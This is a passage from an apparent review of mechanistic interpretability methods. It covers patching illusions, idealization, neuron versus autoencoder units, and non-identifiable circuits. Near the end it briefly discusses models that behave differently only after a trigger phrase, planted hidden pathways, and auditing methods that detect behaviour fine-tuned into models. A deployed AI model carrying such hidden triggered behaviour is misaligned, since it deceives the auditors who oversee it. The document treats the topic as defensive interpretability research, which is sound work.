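Linear maps can also produce false matches. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a direction, which means replacing only the part of an activation that lies along it. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

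h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2·2 + 1 = 5. The second patch uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, so it produces the right output through a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

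Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send. One search covered the layer 8 MLP, which seems to play little part in the task. Another covered the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. When that share is above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

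| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP computes 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on later layers. Most of the MLP patch's effect depended on these dimensions, whereas the residual stream patch worked almost as well without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion. They also found directions with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

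Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a valid direction can have a disconnected part. Their example is h₃ in the tiny network, which clearly carries the signal. When they removed its disconnected part, the patch kept only 20% of its effect, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

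That calculation depends on scale. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened version. If we stretch it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. But then the false direction also passes the test, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects it. So we can't use the tiny network to judge whether the test works. The result for GPT-2 small is better evidence, especially the −8% for the whole MLP, which involves no choice of direction or scale.

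Wu and colleagues also dispute that the MLP patch succeeded. It changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that consistently removes half the difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

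The two sides therefore define success differently. Wu and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the network's answers after many swaps, including swaps on new examples, match the algorithm's predictions. Makelov and colleagues also require that the patch act through a pathway the network uses on normal inputs. They still agree about this MLP. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, got an accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position.

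Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation. The MLP might contain two real position signals that normally cancel out, and patching one direction would separate them. They consider this unlikely, partly because the effect doesn't depend on the MLP's learned weights.

A patch with a high success rate can still work through the wrong pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models' behaviour did not change. When the planted pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful DAS patches on a task about gender worked mainly through them. DAS still succeeded when Liu and Chen kept it away from the directions that the model really uses.

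This supports Makelov and colleagues' main point that matching outputs is not enough to show that an explanation describes the normal mechanism, but it doesn't show how often networks contain such pathways naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It shows that common interventions push activations outside their normal range, which is harmless for some claims and misleading for others, but it offers no general way to tell these cases apart. For now, the best precautions are to search in the residual stream and to check which components write to a direction and read from it, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

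### Grounds for rejection

A failed test is a reason to reject a particular claim, and sometimes a weaker claim survives.

| Result | Claim to reject | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks score as high as the trained one | This score is evidence of a learned mechanism | The network has learned one, but this method can't detect it |
| Activations from other inputs leave the answer unchanged | The component carries information that distinguishes these inputs | The network relies on the component's usual output |
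| Ablation has little effect | The behaviour depends on this component alone | The component normally contributes, but others can take over |
| A smaller subset has the same effect | The whole group is necessary | The group contains enough to change the answer |
| An alignment map fails on new values | This map has found a general variable | The algorithm is right, but the map overfitted |
| A patch needs the disconnected part of its direction, and patching the whole component does nothing | The patch is good evidence of the normal pathway | The patch is useful for control, or two signals cancel out |

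When an explanation fails a test, the next step depends on why it failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates errors that come from too little data, from a type of explanation that fits the network poorly, and from measuring something other than what the claim is about. If there is too little data, researchers should repeat the experiment before rejecting anything. If even the best circuit predicts the network's behavior badly, they should reject circuits of that kind, because more data won't help. If they measured the wrong thing, they need to weaken the claim or run a different experiment.

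Joshi and colleagues describe a common case of the last problem. A successful patch shows that changing some components is sufficient to change the output on average, but researchers often present those components as necessary. To support both sufficiency and necessity, they should test whether inserting the activations produces the behaviour and whether removing them stops it. Even then, another set of components might be able to produce the same behaviour.

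Rejecting an explanation outright is justified when it fails on the inputs it is supposed to cover and no weaker version answers the original question. For example, someone who wants to know where Qwen3-0.6B stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France should reject the 12 neurons from the capital questions as the answer. The model needs their constant signal, but that doesn't explain how it chooses Paris over Stockholm.

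## Telling a harmless simplification from a false explanation

Explanations that pass these tests still contain falsehoods. The circuit for the indirect object task leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and the formula for the S-Inhibition Heads has an average error of 7%. Neither flaw justifies rejecting the explanation. But anyone can defend a bad explanation by calling its errors simplifications, so researchers need a way to tell which errors matter.

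*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares two models that both contain known falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they didn't interact, and physicists still use it. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. That assumption didn't last, because it put too much of the blame on farms.

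### Theories of idealization

*The Idealization of Causation in Mechanistic Explanation* (Love and Nathan, 2015) distinguishes idealization, which puts a deliberate falsehood into a model, from abstraction, which only leaves things out. The London Underground map does both, since it omits the streets and draws winding tunnels as straight lines. A circuit diagram that omits 118 attention heads is an abstraction. But a researcher who runs the circuit alone has to give those heads some activation, and fixing it at an average is an idealization, because their activations normally vary with the input.

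Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) notes that philosophers increasingly recognize the importance of idealization but don't agree on what it is or what justifies it. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that there are three types, each with its own justification:

- Galilean idealization makes a problem manageable. Scientists distort the system because they can't yet handle the full version, and they expect to remove the distortion later.
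- Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon.
- Multiple-models idealization uses several models that may contradict each other, because no single model serves every purpose.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide an example of the Galilean type in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They wanted to estimate how much each neuron affects a prediction, which is hard because the network is non-linear. For instance, its activation function multiplies an input x by a factor that depends on x. They froze such factors at their current values, which greatly reduced the computation needed for the estimates. They used the distorted network only to choose neurons and then tested those neurons in the original network, so the final result doesn't depend on the distortion.

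The philosopher Michael Strevens developed the minimalist view. As Sullivan describes it, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the phenomenon. Physicists can check whether the ideal gas law meets this condition by using a more accurate equation:

PV / nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant, T the temperature and v the volume per unit of gas. The terms with B and C correct for interactions between particles. Without them, the equation is the ideal gas law. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, B/v is about −0.005, so the ideal gas law is off by half a percent. At fifty times that density, B/v is about −0.25, which is too large to ignore, so physicists need another law.

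Sullivan adds that the ideal gas law is worth keeping even though physicists can remove its false assumption that gas molecules don't interact. The law shows that these interactions are irrelevant under ordinary conditions, which is harder to see in the longer equation that includes them.

Other philosophers allow more serious distortions. Catherine Elgin holds that a falsehood can aid understanding if it draws attention to a feature it shares with the real system. Angela Potochnik holds that a model can misdescribe even important causes if they lie outside the causal pattern that interests the scientist. In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Wayne says that accepting only "harmless" idealizations as explanatory is an untenable half-measure.

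Love and Nathan show that biologists often distort the causes that a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe. A typical diagram of gene expression shows a single molecule, called a transcription factor, binding to DNA and so switching on a gene. This is wrong in three ways. The molecule works only as part of a larger complex. No particular complex makes a difference, because complexes constantly fall off the DNA and others of the same type replace them. And whether the gene switches on depends on how much transcription factor the cell contains relative to the molecules that block the gene. A ratio of 3:1 might switch the gene on when 2:1 would not, but the diagram doesn't show ratios.

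Love and Nathan say that biologists already know the details the diagram leaves out, so it isn't a sketch they will complete when they know more, as some philosophers would say. They argue that keeping the diagram makes sense only because biologists don't use mechanistic explanations in isolation.

Circuit diagrams have similar faults. The statement "the Name Mover Heads copy the right name" resembles the single bound molecule, since other heads take over if a researcher removes the Name Mover Heads. An arrow from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads doesn't show that position matters more than twice as much as name. The diagram is still useful because the formula supplies that information separately. Someone who had only the diagram could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what an ablation would do.

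### A procedure for checking a distortion

Sullivan turns the philosophy of idealization into a framework for explanations of AI models. Its questions are what purpose an idealization serves, which scientific practice it belongs to, which ideals govern that practice, how researchers turn those ideals into rules for evaluation, and how they present the result to users. On the minimalist view, for example, the ideals are simplicity and isolating the factors that make a difference, and the corresponding rule is to distort only the factors that don't.

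The framework concerns only how an explanation distorts the AI model. An explanation of a network that predicts disease can be accurate even if the network itself misrepresents the disease.

Sullivan applies the minimalist view to methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a decision. One of them, LIME, approximates the model near a single input with a simple linear formula. In one comparison, the best such method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time. Sullivan argues that critics can't reject a method on that basis alone, because the errors might concern things that make no difference. However, other researchers produced LIME explanations that hid the feature that most influenced the decision, which directly breaks the minimalist rule. Sullivan concludes that leading methods of this kind often fail as idealizations, but that researchers can improve them.

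For mechanistic explanations, these ideas suggest four steps:

1. Name the distortion. State what the explanation leaves out or misdescribes.
2. Ask whether the claim depends on it. The same distortion can be harmless for one claim and fatal for another.
3. Relax it. Put back some of what is missing, or replace the false assumption with a different one.
4. Check whether the claim survives, and on which inputs.

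In the Dutch model, the distortion was the 5 km limit for roads. That limit didn't affect an estimate of how much nitrogen came from farms, but extending it would change a comparison of farms with roads, so that comparison is invalid.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third step is necessary. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that the standard account of removing idealizations is too demanding because it requires scientists to get close to a fully realistic theory. Using examples from physics, they describe looser ways to check an idealization within a model, by comparing models, and through measurement. These checks help with neural networks because nobody has a complete, understandable explanation to compare a circuit with. Researchers can instead restore a few components, compare the circuit with a more detailed one, or measure what the original network does.

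### Circuits that omit most components

Arora and colleagues studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "are" after "The parents". They found circuits of about 200 MLP neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness. The model has more than 450,000 such neurons, so the circuits omit over 99.9% of them.

To check this omission, Arora and colleagues also ablated the circuit and kept the remaining neurons. They call the result completeness:

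completeness = (network without the circuit − empty) / (full network − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" again means everything is ablated. A low completeness score is good, despite the name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and it has a completeness of 0 because nothing outside it can do the task.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full network and 0 in the empty one. If the circuit alone reaches 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the network without the circuit still reaches 1.6, completeness is 0.4. These results are consistent with the claim that the circuit is enough to do most of the task, but not with the claim that the network does the task only through it.

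The 200-neuron circuits did well on both measures, so their omissions are harmless for the sentences Arora and colleagues tested, which came from four simple templates. A claim about verb agreement in all English sentences would need a wider test, because neurons that make no difference in these templates may matter in sentences with unusual structures.

### Replacing activations with averages

Average-value ablation distorts a component's output in two ways. It makes the output the same for every input, and it may set the output to a value the component never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half would be set to 5.

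The result also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. For example, the averages Wang and colleagues used still contained the information that a name should come next. This is harmless for the claim that certain heads determine whether the network outputs "Mary" or "John", but it would be a mistake to conclude that the same heads explain why the network outputs a name at all.

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities shows how much the replacement value can matter. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the answer margin, but replacing their activations with averages over other capital questions left it almost unchanged. Averaging is the better test of the claim that these neurons distinguish Paris from Stockholm, and that claim fails. But it would wrongly suggest that the model can do without the neurons, because it preserves the constant signal that the model depends on.

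We can relax the distortion here by trying a different replacement value, though the choice doesn't always matter. Yavuz's second study tested neurons in Qwen3-1.7B that were chosen by their effect when set to zero. Replacing their activations with zeros removed 131% of the margin, and replacing them with activations from unrelated questions removed 137%. The claim that those neurons carry question-specific information therefore doesn't depend on using zeros.

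### Why researchers turned from neurons to learned features

Choosing units is also a simplification, because an explanation treats each unit as a part with its own job. Neurons once seemed unsuitable as units. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

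The leading explanation was superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps only slightly with the others. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent whether a text mentions a car, mentions a cat, or is in French. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

car = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87)

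A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If the text mentions only a car, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the two false readings. But if the text mentions both a car and a cat, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the car and cat readings are each only about 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. The first neuron responds to all three features, so studying it alone would be confusing.

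If networks work this way, researchers have to recover the directions before they can explain anything. They usually train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list of features f and then tries to reconstruct x:

f = g(W₁(x − b) + c), reconstruction = W₂f + b

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c. The function g typically sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but limits how many features can be active at once, in the hope that each feature will represent one understandable property. Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with eight times as many features as the original activations have numbers. The set of features is also called a dictionary.

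An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and the remaining error can contain information that the network uses. Following standard practice, Arora and colleagues allowed the error term into the circuits they built from autoencoder features.

Dictionaries also depend on choices unrelated to the network. In a larger autoencoder, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A "car" feature, for example, might become "sports car" and "police car" features. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to decide which version is right. A general feature can also stop firing on some of its examples because a more specific feature has absorbed them.

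In 2025 Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. The same year, Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries have no canonical size. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed, but many of the larger dictionaries' features were combinations of simpler ones. So a bigger dictionary doesn't bring researchers steadily closer to a complete list of basic units.

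### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining Inception v1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy for people to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. The small networks' neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, those neurons should have combined unrelated things.

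For language models, the evidence is less complete. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

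The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might count two unrelated jobs. The figure also depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes. Cammarata acknowledges both points and advises against relying on a single score.

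In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied which inputs make it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the text asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

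They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap's 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts the functions a neuron has across all inputs, while Shone and Dunlap count how often it performs two at the same moment. A neuron with five unrelated functions could pass Shone and Dunlap's test if it performed them one at a time. That may be good enough for explaining a single prediction, but not for labeling a neuron once and relying on the label everywhere.

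Shone and Dunlap interpret the contributions with the J-lens, which is itself an idealization. It estimates how a small change in a layer's activations affects the output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average everywhere. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy estimates that corrupt the average. Their improved version mostly works by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings, and it identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Repeating the count of unrelated concepts with the improved lens would help check whether the 1% depends on this distortion.

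Earlier researchers had compared autoencoder features with an MLP's outputs. Arora and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using the activations of the neurons inside the MLP, which made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Features still had a slight advantage until Arora and colleagues also switched to the method with frozen factors. Neuron circuits were then about as small and faithful as feature circuits. So at least for this task, the apparent advantage of learned features came from how researchers had measured neurons.

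### How many neurons a prediction needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Cammarata's view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized MLPs out of many. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each pass, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

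In one experiment, researchers ablated a neuron and then replaced its activations with values simulated from its description. When the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Even so, Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

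| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. This weakens the claim that the network as a whole is easy to understand, because nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions for every token. It doesn't refute the claim that most individual neurons are understandable.

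Tigges and colleagues' result also depends on which neurons they ablated. They ablated none of the model's shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that to 12%. The finding that many neurons are dispensable still holds, but the exact share depends on these choices.

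Other critics reject the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Both can be right even if most neurons have one main function, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how they work together.

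### Whether one decomposition is the true one

Cammarata and the defenders of sparse autoencoders often both assume that a network has natural parts and the task is to find them. Williams and colleagues reject this assumption. They point out that interpretability researchers write about "the true, disentangled features" and about carving networks at their joints, but have no evidence that a unique division exists.

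Williams and colleagues base their argument on a comparison with biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true division of nature. They think the same applies to networks, so researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. On this view, a feature for cars and a feature for sports cars can both be useful, and feature splitting is a problem only for someone who assumes that one level of detail must be correct.

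A realist can reply that some divisions fit the network better than others, whatever the researcher's purpose. An MLP's neurons are special because the network applies its non-linear function to each one separately. If we described the same activations along rotated axes, the function would no longer act on each number independently. The MLP's outputs have no such special axes, which may be why Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times larger when they used those outputs.

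The realist also has a good answer about random seeds. Pluralism explains why a large and a small dictionary can both be acceptable, since they describe the network at different levels of detail, but not why two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data for the same purpose, should differ. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, researchers have reason to suspect that it comes partly from the autoencoder's training.

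Neither reply shows that there is only one true decomposition. The argument for neurons applies only inside MLPs, not to the residual stream or to how attention heads work together. Even inside MLPs, Shone and Dunlap found that facts involve many neurons, so an explanation of how a model recalls a fact may need larger units. Given this evidence, neurons are a sensible starting point for studying MLPs, and anyone who uses learned features needs to show that those features add something.

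Usefulness still depends on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose networks completely, and towards near-term safety work and studying models at different levels of abstraction. This is a decision about priorities, so it isn't evidence that a complete decomposition is impossible.

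### What each choice leaves out

Each kind of unit hides something different, and that determines which claims researchers need to check.

| Units | What they leave out or distort | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention heads | Separate signals within one head | "This head carries only this information" |
| MLP neurons | Attention, weak activations that an analysis drops, and concepts spread over many neurons | "These neurons are all that matters" |
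| Sparse autoencoder features | The reconstruction error and anything the dictionary failed to learn | "The network doesn't represent this" |

Researchers usually check such omissions by averaging their effect over many inputs, which can hide large errors on a few of them. For example, the 2.9% rise in loss is an average over tokens. It could come from a small increase on every token, or entirely from 1% of the tokens, in which case the loss on those tokens would increase by 2.9 times the model's average loss.

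Average-value ablation can hide rare behaviour too. Suppose a component's activation is 10 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.01, so replacing the activation with the average changes almost nothing on 999 inputs but removes nearly the whole signal on the other one. A random sample of 40 inputs has a 4% chance of including such an input, and a researcher would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance.

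Rare inputs matter especially for safety. Replying to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people originally studied networks' internals partly to find harmful behaviour that nobody expected. For example, a model might behave differently only after a particular phrase. An explanation that omits the components responsible could reproduce the model's behaviour on ordinary text almost perfectly and still be false about the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

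Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting the largest errors along with the average, and by restoring omitted components on inputs where their activations are far from normal. But both checks require a sample that contains the rare input. Shone and Dunlap did not need such a sample for models fine-tuned to behave badly. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and used the differences to build auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. These methods work only if the auditor has the original model and the behaviour wasn't already in it.

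## Explanations that pass the same tests

Two explanations can each pass every test researchers know how to run and still contradict each other. In a large network, researchers rarely learn how often this happens, because they look for one explanation and stop when they find it. Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to test a very large share of the possible explanations, and counted the ones that passed.

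### Counting explanations

Their first network computes XOR, which means it takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. No network of this kind can compute XOR in a single step, so this one has to compute intermediate results, such as whether at least one input is 1. A mechanistic explanation has to identify those intermediate results and the neurons that compute them.

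Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they tested whether each possible subnetwork still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted every interpretation that fitted the neuron's activations on ordinary inputs. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

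The algorithm-first search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry their variables. It accepted a mapping from variables to neurons only if the mapping's interchange intervention accuracy was perfect. Although this test is stricter, 159 mappings passed it, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

### Where the large numbers come from

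Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network of the same size in more detail. It had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They list all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits, and comparing them helps explain why the totals are so large.

Some interpretations differ only in the activation threshold that separates 0 from 1. One neuron in the circuit has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when only one input is 1, and its lowest when both are 1. The neuron means "neither input is 1" if the threshold is 0.321, and "the inputs are not both 1" if it is −0.003. Half of the 24 interpretations use each threshold.

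Others disagree only about situations that never arise on ordinary inputs. Call the two neurons in the circuit's second hidden layer P and Q. P is 1 when the inputs are equal, and Q is 1 unless both inputs are 1. In one interpretation, the output is the opposite of P. In another, the output is 1 only if P is 0 and Q is 1. These disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which can't happen normally because the inputs differ whenever P is 0, so Q is 1.

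A researcher could create that situation by running the network on the inputs 0 and 1 but giving Q the activation it has when both inputs are 1. The interpretation that ignores Q predicts an output of 1, and the other predicts 0. The circuit-first search didn't include such swaps, so it counted both interpretations.

The algorithm-first search did include swaps, and it left far fewer explanations of the same network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four fitted, with 12 mappings in total. Even these four include duplicates. One amounts to "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1", and another to "it is false that both inputs are 1 or that neither is". The second is the first with every intermediate value negated, so no swap could separate them. Méloux and colleagues set out to exclude variants that only negate a gate, but the other two formulas on their list form a pair of the same kind.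 Counting each pair once leaves two formulas and six mappings.

The explanations that pass the stricter test still differ in substance. The longer formula works out that exactly one input is 1, then needlessly checks that at least one is. With the shorter formula, "at least one input is 1" can be assigned to either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer. So the huge totals partly reflect a weak test and repeated counting, but even the stricter test leaves more than one explanation.

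### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on different logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that included more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

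A network that has to perform more tasks has less room for redundancy. To test whether this reduces the number of explanations, Méloux and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of three neurons to compute between one and six gates at once. The number fell significantly up to four gates and then showed no clear change. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. But language models also have vastly more neurons, and these experiments don't show whether the effect of more tasks outweighs the effect of more neurons.

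Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

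For a more realistic task, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones. Its first layers were too large to search fully, so they searched only the last few, which had three neurons each before the output. Using the activations that real images produced, they found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. Any valid circuit for the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

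Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these findings might not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each flip a language model's answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that share few connections and each do the indirect object task perfectly, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These results show that the problem exists in language models but not how big it is, because nobody can list every explanation of models this large.

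### Two pathways to the same output

Redundancy can produce such ties. In a tiny network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, nodes A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Ablation can't distinguish among the circuits with A alone, B alone and both nodes, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied. No other preference based only on the network's structure can break this tie, because swapping the names A and B gives the same network.

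To tell the circuits apart, the researcher has to change a node while keeping the input fixed. The table shows the network's real output and each circuit's prediction. Changing a node that a circuit leaves out doesn't affect that circuit's prediction.

| Change | Real output | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
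| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

When the input X is 0, setting A to 1 eliminates only the circuit with B alone, so the researcher also has to set B to 1 in a second experiment to eliminate the circuit with A alone. If X is already 1, setting either node to 1 changes nothing, and every circuit passes. Both experiments are interchange interventions, because 1 is the activation each node has when X is 1.

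Just as removing questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations, adding questions can never increase it. If Z(Q) is the set of explanations that answer every question in a list Q correctly, and a longer list Q′ contains all of Q, then

Z(Q′) ⊆ Z(Q)

In the example, the number of circuits that pass the tests falls from three to two and then to one. It can also fall to zero, in which case no explanation of the admissible kind is right and the researcher needs a different kind.

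The rule doesn't apply to researchers who only check the average error. An explanation that is wrong on 20% of trials for one question fails a 10% limit. If the researchers add three easy questions on which it is never wrong, its average error falls to 5% and it passes. They can prevent this by applying the limit to each question separately.

More data from the same experiment won't distinguish the explanations either. Suppose a researcher gives the three circuits that pass the ablation test a probability of one third each. All three predict the ordinary outputs with certainty, so the probabilities will still be one third after a million more runs. In a real network, the hard part is finding an experiment for which the candidates predict different results, especially if one pathway takes over only on certain inputs.

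### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that the observations don't constrain the explanation enough, so many explanations fit them. It mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination means that the network has several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, as in the example of A and B. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as ablation.

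Underspecification can arise when an autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations. If one such autoencoder has a feature for speech, s, and one for music, m, Joshi and colleagues point out that another could blend the two and reconstruct just as well. It could use s + m and s − m, for example, because s and m can be calculated from their sum and difference. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a feature represents speech.

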